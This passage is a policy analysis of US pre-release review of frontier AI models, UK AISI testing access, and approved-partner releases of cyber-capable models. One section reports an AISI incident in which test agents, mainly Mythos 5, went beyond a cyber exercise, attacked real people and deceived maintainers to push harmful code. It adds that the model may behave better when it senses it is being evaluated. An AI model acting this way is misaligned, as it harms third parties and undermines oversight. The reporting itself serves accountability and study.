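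Protect Democracy filed requests on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). By mid-September the government had sent 132 pages, a disclosure that the AI commentator Gary Marcus called "very partly" successful in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the trusted partners, and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

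ONCD answered on October 30 for itself and three other agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. ONCD did have to describe what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through the list:

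- **The framework:** a seven-page document dated July 31, 2026, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- **The legal basis:** a seven-page draft of the executive order dated May 24, which includes discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
- **The trusted partners:** 28 records, 46 pages in total, from June 25 to September 17. Nearly all are emails telling labs which partners the government had cleared for a covered model before its release.

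The government withheld the partners' names partly as confidential business information, because the names come from customer lists that labs had submitted. That reason is plausible for the names, but it would not justify withholding the criteria for choosing the partners.

ONCD withheld the framework itself partly under the exemption for national security, which applies only to properly classified information. Protect Democracy had argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the order classifies only the benchmark, and that the framework appeared to be unclassified because officials had reportedly acknowledged it and shown it to private companies. Showing it to companies doesn't prove that it is unclassified, since contractors with security clearances routinely see classified documents. It is harder to believe that the government could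 not release any part of the seven pages, even with the sensitive passages blacked out. A rule on how a company applies, for instance, would be of little use to a foreign intelligence service.

ONCD also invoked an exemption that protects internal deliberation and communications with the president. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had filed his own request, had argued in August that final agency decisions are "textbook public records" and that ONCD has no executive privilege. A finished framework looks more like a decision than a deliberation. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by November 6.

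### Whether the scheme is licensing in practice

The White House's position is that the timing and scope of a review rest with the companies. Its critics call the result a licensing system. They include Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who told Semafor that officials were building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". (Conner repeated the charge in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so the two articles are one voice.)

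Other critics have nearly the opposite complaint. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, criticizing their weakness as much as their secrecy. The Congressional Research Service likewise warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Under a licence requirement, a company needs permission before it acts, an official can refuse, and the company is penalised if it goes ahead anyway. The order contains none of these features. Under it, developers "would be able to" submit models, and no official can refuse permission. The White House is therefore right, on the text alone, that the order does not create a licence requirement.

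The conduct is harder to reconcile with its position. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the June request over GPT-5.6 as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. ONCD and the White House science office made the request more than a month before the framework was ready. When the wider launch followed, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", which implies that OpenAI did not control the timing itself.

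The withheld emails suggest the same thing. If Bot Mutiny's description is accurate, officials were clearing named partners from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. The order describes labs and the government choosing partners together. The process Bot Mutiny describes, in which labs sent in customer lists and received back the names of those cleared, is closer to government approval, although nobody outside knows whether officials ever rejected a name.

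The critics have weaker evidence for the third feature, a penalty. Conner writes that the administration is "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", and cites its treatment of Anthropic. Commerce did force two Anthropic models off the market ten days after Trump signed the order, which showed every lab what the government could do. But Conner doesn't show that Anthropic had refused to submit either model for testing, and concedes that the action may have been legitimate. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about military terms of use. There is no public case of a lab being penalized for declining a pre-release review. Google, by contrast, gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release in July, and Forlini mentions no restriction or delay.

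Review is voluntary in law, but the leading labs would take a serious risk by refusing. Smaller firms have more freedom, mainly because many of their models probably fall below the threshold. For the leading labs, the arrangement is in some ways worse than a licence. Licensing laws normally provide published criteria, a deadline for the decision, and a right of appeal, but a lab that holds back a launch at the government's request gets none of these.

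Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Conner imagines the administration approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other. Nobody has produced evidence of anything like this, but because the names and the criteria are both secret, even an honest administration could not easily disprove the accusation.

### What a firm outside the briefings can know

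Firms that did not attend the August meetings have to decide whether to volunteer based on partial information, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that some won't volunteer for that reason. The middle column below draws on the order and on press accounts of the framework, which are less reliable, especially since officials said the framework was still changing.

| Question | What the firm can find out | What is not public |
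|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover our model? | The NSA director decides, and a developer can ask. Open-weight models are reportedly exempt. | The benchmark, the threshold, and the meaning of "state-of-the-art" |
| When would we hand it over? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and reportedly in nearly final form | Whether the period restarts if the model changes |
| Who would examine it? | Officials from several agencies | Which ones, and whether CAISI's existing agreements still apply |
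| Could our staff keep using it? | Only to a limited extent, reportedly, and with logs | How strict the limits are |
| Who gets it next? | Partners whom the firm and the government select together | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| What if testers find a problem? | The order gives no power to block a release, but other laws still apply | Whether officials must give reasons, or may ask for more time |
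| Can we withdraw? | The order makes taking part voluntary | Any notice period, and what happens to material already handed over |

Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Mitchell that nobody has a great understanding of what would put a company's model "in the penalty box". If the key terms really have no definition, firms inside the process lack that understanding too, although they have the advantage of having seen the seven pages and knowing whom to call.

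An outside firm can partly make up for this. The order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, so a firm can ask early and request the framework's text, under a nondisclosure agreement if necessary, before it offers access. It should get written answers to at least two of the questions in the right-hand column: whether a corrected model restarts the 30 days, and how much access its own staff would lose. Those answers determine how much a review could delay the launch and disrupt the firm's work. The firm should not promise customers a fixed launch date until it has them.

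The labs' customers also have an interest in the terms. Arthur Rothrock, whose company builds litigation software on AI, supported the lawsuit in a *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), though neither he nor his company was a party. A business like his cannot tell from public documents how to become a trusted partner, or whether a competitor already is one. A company that has asked a lab for early access should assume the lab may give its name to ONCD.

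## Testing access for the United Kingdom and other governments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test unreleased models only because labs let it. For about two and a half years, labs gave it generous access, sometimes including versions without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 and the US-first request became public. How much Britain lost then depends on what the labs had promised and what this kind of access can reveal.

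### What labs promised AISI and what it received

AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. Two months later it agreed with its American counterpart, now called CAISI, to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and published the results in November and December 2024.

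The labs' own promises were loose. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with AISI that December. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to work with AISI on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with Microsoft. AISI's short public summaries of these arrangements don't mention a right to test every new model or a minimum testing period, though the agreements themselves may go further.

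In practice, AISI received more access than those summaries suggest. It reported in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of how their safeguards worked. That November it published tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. By July 2026 its staff were attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors to see what the monitors would miss.

Labs had their own reasons for sharing so much with AISI. A tester who knows how a safeguard works can find its weaknesses faster, and labs would rather AISI found them before criminals did. In February 2026, for example, AISI described an automated technique that could get past even the best-defended systems.

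AISI's position was strongest in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

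AISI kept its access after the announcement. In May it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on two simulated cyberattacks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model completed the first in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. No model had completed the second before. Anthropic had improved the model without renaming it, so anyone relying on the April results would have underestimated it.

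### What AISI found by testing Mythos 5 without its safeguards

In late July 2026, AISI was trying out a new simulated network for cyber tests. It ran 122 trials across seven models, each with the task of breaking into the network and retrieving a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, which it could do as a "trusted testing partner" but an ordinary customer could not.

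On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the test system. They found that some agents had gone beyond the exercise and taken actions directed at real people and organisations. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then reviewed the records.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
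| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived people to do so. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

The 21% figure (nine of 43 runs) is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. AISI also set the task up wrongly in some runs, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed without breaking the rules. Agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed, so faulty instructions do not explain every case. The comparison between models is probably more informative than the percentage, though the same problems affect it.

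AISI published its account on August 4, a week after the discovery. It acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time. It arranged to work with METR, an independent evaluator, on an outside review.

On October 23 AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why the model had acted this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed the count of nine runs in 43. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the test as a simulation and looked at the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly,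 it said an attack would harm real people.

That second result weakens the most reassuring explanation, that the model mistook real people for simulated ones. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because a model may answer a direct question differently from how it reasons during a task. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. A lab studying its own model could not easily have made that comparison, since competitors have little reason to give each other access to models with the filters off.

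Both studies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The difference matters to a company deciding whether to give a newer model access to its systems. Better training should also improve the model's behaviour at work, but if the model has only learned to recognise tests, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Outsiders would not have known that the question was open if they had seen only Anthropic's study.

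AISI ran this test after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to approved partners, so the discovery depended on how deep AISI's access was, not on getting the model early.

### September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and gave it only to approved partners. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), although similar American organisations had received it (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The Financial Times's sources described concern in Whitehall and within AISI (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

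Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". This doesn't explain why a government tester had to wait with everybody else, since AISI had received Mythos Preview in April even though Anthropic restricted that model too.

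OpenAI may have treated AISI differently. On September 28, AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It found that in simulations the model attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI had the model by then, but the publication date does not show whether OpenAI provided it before launch.

On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported the US-first request that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had made to both companies. According to Stan, a senior administration official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

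That description fits badly with events in 2024, when the British and American institutes tested two new models together. The official may have meant only the period since the June executive order, or that US agencies had always finished their own tests before AISI began. Either way, the companies received a specific request in September, which suggests they hadn't been treating the policy as settled.

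AISI's response was restrained. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model. AISI depends on the labs' goodwill, so it had little to gain from a public quarrel with one of them.

The existence of the request is well established even though the US official was anonymous, because a British official separately confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The omission of Mythos 5.1 is even better established, because the evidence is Anthropic's own announcement and de Zoete's acknowledgement.

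It is less certain that the request caused the omission. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) writes that the White House "ordered" companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched that model, already restricted, on September 1. Unless the order came that day, either it came earlier than Butcher says or Anthropic restricted the model for another reason. Politico reported that Anthropic *appeared* to have agreed to the request so far. Officials most likely raised the matter privately before the launch, since Anthropic said at the time that it was coordinating access with the government, but nobody has published evidence of such a conversation.

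The models launched on September 22 raise a similar problem. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats them as the ones the White House wanted held back, and counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Neither company had confirmed this to Kelly by publication. The timing is also odd, because the companies had launched the models two days before the story appeared. If US agencies had finished testing by then, the request no longer prevented AISI from testing the models. Otherwise, the labs were releasing models that an ally's testers could not yet examine in depth. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can use it like any other customer, but it would lose its head start and its access to the version without filters.

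### What AISI has received since

On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. According to Butcher's summary of the story, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Reuters asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic about the report and received no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes mainly from one newspaper.

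The reports also differ on AISI's access. Butcher writes that the administration restored it, while The Straits Times reported more narrowly that American developers can give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The difference matters to AISI because the White House can remove its own objection, but each lab must still provide its model.

Anthropic seems to have given AISI access to its next model, Mythos 5.2, before launch. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model's system card, the document in which a lab describes a new model and its test results, and includes a section on AISI's testing. Labs normally publish a system card at launch, so the testing probably took place before then.

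How much access AISI had is less clear. The section is in the card's chapter on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), not the one on hacking. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so AISI could have studied the model's alignment without receiving a version suitable for a full cyber test. It may therefore have regained access, but less than it had in July.

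It is unknown whether AISI received Google's Gemini 4 before release, or whether it ever received Mythos 5.1. AISI's list of publications up to October 26 has no post devoted to Gemini 4, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. This is weak evidence of lost access, because an institute can test a model without publishing the results, or publish them months later.

A lab that wanted to repair the damage could say which models it has given AISI and when. The dates would let British officials check whether the reversal had changed anything, without revealing what the tests found.

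### Other governments as testers

Other governments had less testing access to lose than the United Kingdom did. If AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos Preview, the most worrying model of the spring, then none of the seven other governments in the table below received it for testing. "Unknown" in the table means that this comparison lacks the information. It does not mean that a government never asked for access or that a lab refused it.

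| Government | Arrangements related to testing | Asked of labs | Promised by labs | Received from labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Joint testing agreement with the US institute, 2024 | Access before release | Voluntary cooperation, with agreements from Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Several models before release and some without cyber filters, but not Mythos 5.1 at launch |
| European Commission (AI Office) | Legal authority over general-purpose models under the AI Act | Unknown | Unknown | Not Mythos Preview in April; otherwise unknown |
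| Germany | Joint statement with the UK on AI safety and security, June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Not Mythos Preview in April; otherwise unknown |
| Japan | Leads a G7 project on AI safety | Unknown | Unknown | Not Mythos Preview in April; otherwise unknown |
| South Korea | Venue for a meeting of the international network of testing institutes, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Not Mythos Preview in April; otherwise unknown |
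| Canada | Partnership with AISI, announced by May 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Not Mythos Preview in April; otherwise unknown |
| Australia | Agreement with AISI, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Not Mythos Preview in April; otherwise unknown |
| India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not Mythos Preview in April; otherwise unknown |

Agreements between governments do not necessarily give them access to models. Australia's institute agreed with AISI to work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings. That can give Australian officials better methods and an early look at British results, but a lab still decides who may test its model. The 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States was unusual in covering shared access to models, according to AISI's summary.

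The US-first request could also affect governments without their own access if they rely on what AISI learns. When AISI receives a model late, it has fewer findings to share with Australia, and every government that reads its publications waits longer for them.

Demand for independent results extends well beyond Britain. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* argues that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. But OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported an American standards body. Either could produce good tests, but creating one would not by itself give other governments the means to check the results.

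A government that wants access should therefore ask a lab directly which version of a model it would receive and whether American agencies would have to finish testing first. A general statement of goodwill toward AISI will not include these details.

### Whether US agencies should test first

The best argument for the US-first request is that it gives defenders time to repair American systems before the model spreads. The White House gave this as its aim, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle.

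This is a stronger reason for delaying access by hundreds of foreign companies than for delaying AISI. A company might lose control of the model or use it carelessly on real systems, whereas AISI is supposed to run it against simulated ones. The distinction isn't perfect, because AISI shares work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on using AI for defence, and the British government plans to protect its own departments with frontier models, so testing access could lead to wider British use. But American and British hospitals run much of the same software, so if AISI finds a flaw and reports it to the software's maker, the repair protects both countries.

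The July incident gives Washington a more specific objection. AISI had let powerful agents onto the open internet without filters or live monitoring, and people outside the test had to deal with the results. A US official could reasonably ask whether AISI should receive the next model on the same terms. However, the official who spoke to Politico did not give this as a reason, and the incident would justify demanding better containment more than it would justify making AISI wait until American agencies have had access. AISI (2026) says it has since done extensive work on the security and monitoring of its tests.

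Secrecy may be another motive. AISI published its Mythos Preview results within a week, whereas the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports. An early British evaluation could reveal capabilities that American officials would prefer to keep secret while they repair systems. If that is the concern, AISI could start testing immediately and agree to publish later. Withholding models from AISI would not make them safe from theft. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports.

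However, if a lab keeps its launch date, giving US agencies a head start of up to 30 days under the federal framework reduces AISI's testing time by the same amount. The lab then has less chance to act on what AISI finds.

Limiting how deeply AISI can test a model would probably do more harm than delaying the test. The July test found something important even after release because AISI could remove the filters and read what the agents had done. An earlier test through the ordinary interface might well have missed it. If British negotiators have to give something up, they should accept a later start rather than a version with its safeguards in place.

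The loss of an independent check is harder to measure. US agencies may test models well, but the benchmark at the centre of their review is classified, and no published term requires them to share results with allies. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that British officials feared Washington alone would review frontier AI. Without AISI, they would have to trust conclusions they could not reproduce. The October disagreement over why newer models behaved better shows what a second examiner adds, because each side had studied the same behaviour and explained it differently.

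Allies also had reasons to distrust American promises before September. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June export-control order had shut out non-Americans, including cyber defenders in partner countries. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described Washington's politics as volatile and the treatment of Anthropic as a public display of what the US government could do. The British government's public response was milder than these commentators' views. It lobbied privately and, according to The Telegraph, got the request withdrawn in about two weeks.

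Britain had enough influence to change the policy quickly, so the damage may have been small. But it needed a minister's intervention to recover access it had already arranged with the labs themselves, and a smaller ally might not have succeeded. The episode also gives Britain a reason to want legal powers instead of relying on goodwill. Narayan was preparing to say that labs could not be left to regulate themselves. However, the amendments Butcher describes are about operators of critical infrastructure reporting security breaches, and would not give AISI a right to test models.

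The case for US-first testing is therefore a good reason to limit wider release for a short time, but a weak reason to keep AISI waiting. Joint testing would address most of the American concern, because US agencies would still learn of dangerous capabilities before the public did, and both governments could agree on when to publish. The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and they were still working together in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was an easier case because neither government was trying to get access to an American lab's model before the other. Joint testing of the next Mythos or GPT model would require the White House to give up its exclusive period, and AISI would probably have to accept American conditions on containment and publication.

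## Releases limited to approved organisations

After testing, labs released several of the 2026 models that were best at hacking only to approved organisations at first. The labs initially drew up the lists of organisations alone, but by late June the US government was checking the names on at least one of them.

### How Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's members

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. All eleven partners it named when it announced the project in April were American, and it did not name the 40 or so others it admitted. The announcement gave only open-source maintainers a way to apply for access to Claude Mythos Preview.

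Members were to use the model for defence, finding and fixing flaws in their own software and in open-source code. They would also share what they learned with each other "to the extent they're able", which lets each member decide how much to share. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of the cost. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million received from it.

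The list grew on June 2, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries and said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That test favours suppliers, because a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals could pass it, but hardly any single hospital could. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not describe. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government, among others, in the weeks before the expansion, but it presented the choice of members as its own.

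About 200 organisations now had access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this strong, which meant it had admitted at most about one in a thousand. It was going slowly mainly because no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough to let the public use such a model. Expansion also had a practical limit, because checking, reporting and repairing flaws took longer than finding them. Members had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and admitting more organisations would have sent more reports to the same open-source maintainers.

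In October, Anthropic opened an expanded application route to its Cyber Verification Program. Security teams can apply at one of three levels, all of which cover Anthropic's current and future models. Glasswing's members are moving to the Specialized Access level. By default, Anthropic keeps what customers send to a Mythos model for 30 days. A bank that forbids outside storage would have to resolve this before applying, although eligible members who already have an exemption can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2.

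### How OpenAI and Google admit members

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue makes some of OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse security work, and individuals can apply for it. Daybreak Red is for organisations and adds specialised models for riskier jobs, such as writing a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Access to the strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

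OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. It warns that buying its products does not guarantee admission. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Individual members also need a physical security key, and those who joined before this rule had until October 1 to get one.

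Unlike Anthropic's programme, Daybreak Blue does not automatically extend to new models. It loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse requests from Blue members as readily as those from ordinary customers. A security team that relies on Blue may therefore have to stay on an older model or apply for Red.

OpenAI has a separate scheme for companies that sell security services. These companies can put approved functions into their own products, or have their staff run the models and give customers the results. Applications go through several stages, and OpenAI does not promise a place, a model or a date to anyone who expresses interest.

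Google's version is the Fairwind Program, which Flynn (2026) introduced on September 2 in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and ethical record. Members must use phishing-resistant logins, keep track of which employees use the model, and restrict it to their internal security teams. By late October Google counted more than 650 partners, which makes Fairwind look far more generous than Glasswing, but membership does not guarantee access to a particular model. Only some partners get Google's specialised cyber models, and only some got Gemini 4 Carbon when Google announced it.

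### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing a broad release of GPT-5.6 when the White House asked it to limit the launch. According to Axios, the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its two models on June 12. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to make sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. That day Altman told staff that the model would go to a small group of partners first at the government's request, The Information reported. Two days later, OpenAI gave around 20 companies access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

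OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed to the limit as a short-term step because it was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", while OpenAI worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI did not want such a process to become the default because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Approved-partner lists normally put cyber defenders first, so OpenAI was arguing that a list of 20 was too short even for the list's purpose.

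CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios reported on July 8 that the public launch would come on July 9. That was 13 days after the preview began, close to the delay of a couple of weeks that Altman had hoped for.

OpenAI described a smaller role for the government in public than Altman did to staff. The announcement said that OpenAI had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which sounds as if OpenAI was only notifying it. But according to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* also describes the 20 partners as government-approved. If these accounts are right, a company waiting for GPT-5.6 needed the government's consent as well as OpenAI's, and could not have learned this from the announcement.

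In the announcement, OpenAI also gave uncertainty about its safety tests as one reason for a phased release, conceding that such tests cannot capture every way of using a model. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself, which kept it below the most dangerous level on OpenAI's own scale for cyber risk. The government's request explains the 20-company limit, but OpenAI might have released the model in stages anyway.

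Officials had some grounds for concern. A source told Axios that they stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and OpenAI's own results put the model close to Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, still thought the response excessive, calling it "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). That was an overstatement, since GPT-5.6 was on general sale ten days after the article appeared.

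### Does the government now approve partner lists?

On July 17, CNBC cited two unnamed people in reporting that the administration was starting to dictate which companies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews reprinted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A single source said that future rollouts like Glasswing and Daybreak would need the government's explicit approval of the partners. CNBC also reported that the White House would make these choices through Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

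The White House denied this, and an official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases. It had already rejected the suggestion that it had cleared GPT-5.6, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

CNBC's source was describing what would happen in future, but The Next Web's later article *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* said that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists "now require government approval".

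The White House's denial is hard to accept for unreleased models, given Altman's memo and the withheld emails in which ONCD told labs which partners the government had cleared. No lab is known to have ignored the government's answer, though the White House can still argue that labs were free to do so. The denial was also too broad to hold for Mythos 5. An export-control order was in force, so Anthropic legally needed the government's approval to restore the model to some American organisations, and it announced that it had done so "following the US government's approval".

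There is much less evidence that the government approves everyone who joins Daybreak or Glasswing after a release. Both programmes admitted more organisations after CNBC's story left their future in doubt. OpenAI added Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and others in August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Anthropic widened its application route in October. OpenAI's published rules for joining Daybreak mention no government check. Biology may be different, because *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide on the personal site mythos.one, describes a route to Mythos 5.1 for life scientists that Anthropic ran in partnership with the US government.

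### Limited releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta

"Unknown" in the table means that this comparison lacks the information.

| Lab and model | Who asked for the limit | Legal basis | Who got access | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | None needed | About 50 organisations in April, and about 150 more from June | Anthropic never planned a general release |
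| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic at launch, then the Commerce Department | None needed at launch, then an export-control order | A small group of vetted partners, then nobody, then some US organisations | The order applied from June 12 until about July 1, but Anthropic's own limit continued |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | ONCD and the White House science office | None, because it was a request | Around 20 companies | 13 days, from June 26 to July 9 |
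| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google | None needed | Governments and trusted partners | Google announced no general release |
| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, which cited US testing as one reason | None needed | Some Fairwind partners | 13 days, from October 28 to November 10 |
| Meta, Muse models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

GPT-5.6 and Carbon reached the public after the same delay, but only OpenAI's delay is known to have begun with a government request. Mythos 5 is the only model in the table that came under a binding order. In June, the White House asked Meta to let the government test its models, not to restrict who could buy them.

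### Why Gemini 4 Carbon went to defenders first

Google said it was holding Carbon back from the general public because it was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models and wanted to keep adjusting the model's safeguards, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reports that Google also wanted feedback from the first users before a broad release.

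The safeguards mattered because Carbon was very capable without them, scoring 88.2% in Google's own tests on a benchmark for finding security flaws and 54.8% on one for checking whether an attacker could exploit them. By releasing the model first to security teams that had passed a background check, Google could see which legitimate requests the safeguards blocked while keeping the model away from most people who might misuse it.

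KIberblick mentions no government request to limit Carbon, and Google had given defenders early access to models before. In July, it reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners because attackers could also use the technology (Paganini, 2026, *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*). The security firm Wiz was using Gemini 4 Argon by August 19, almost two months before Google released that model to everyone. Carbon's limited initial release therefore looks like Google's own choice. The government's tests may have affected how long the limits lasted, but Google has not said by how much.

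At the launch, Google promised everyone else the model "as soon as possible" but gave no date. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release on November 10. The wait had a small commercial cost for businesses outside Fairwind, which had only three weeks at the introductory prices. Google had set those prices to double on December 1 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

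### Anthropic's November pause

Anthropic went further than a staged launch on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei also delayed the start of training for the next model by at least six weeks, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

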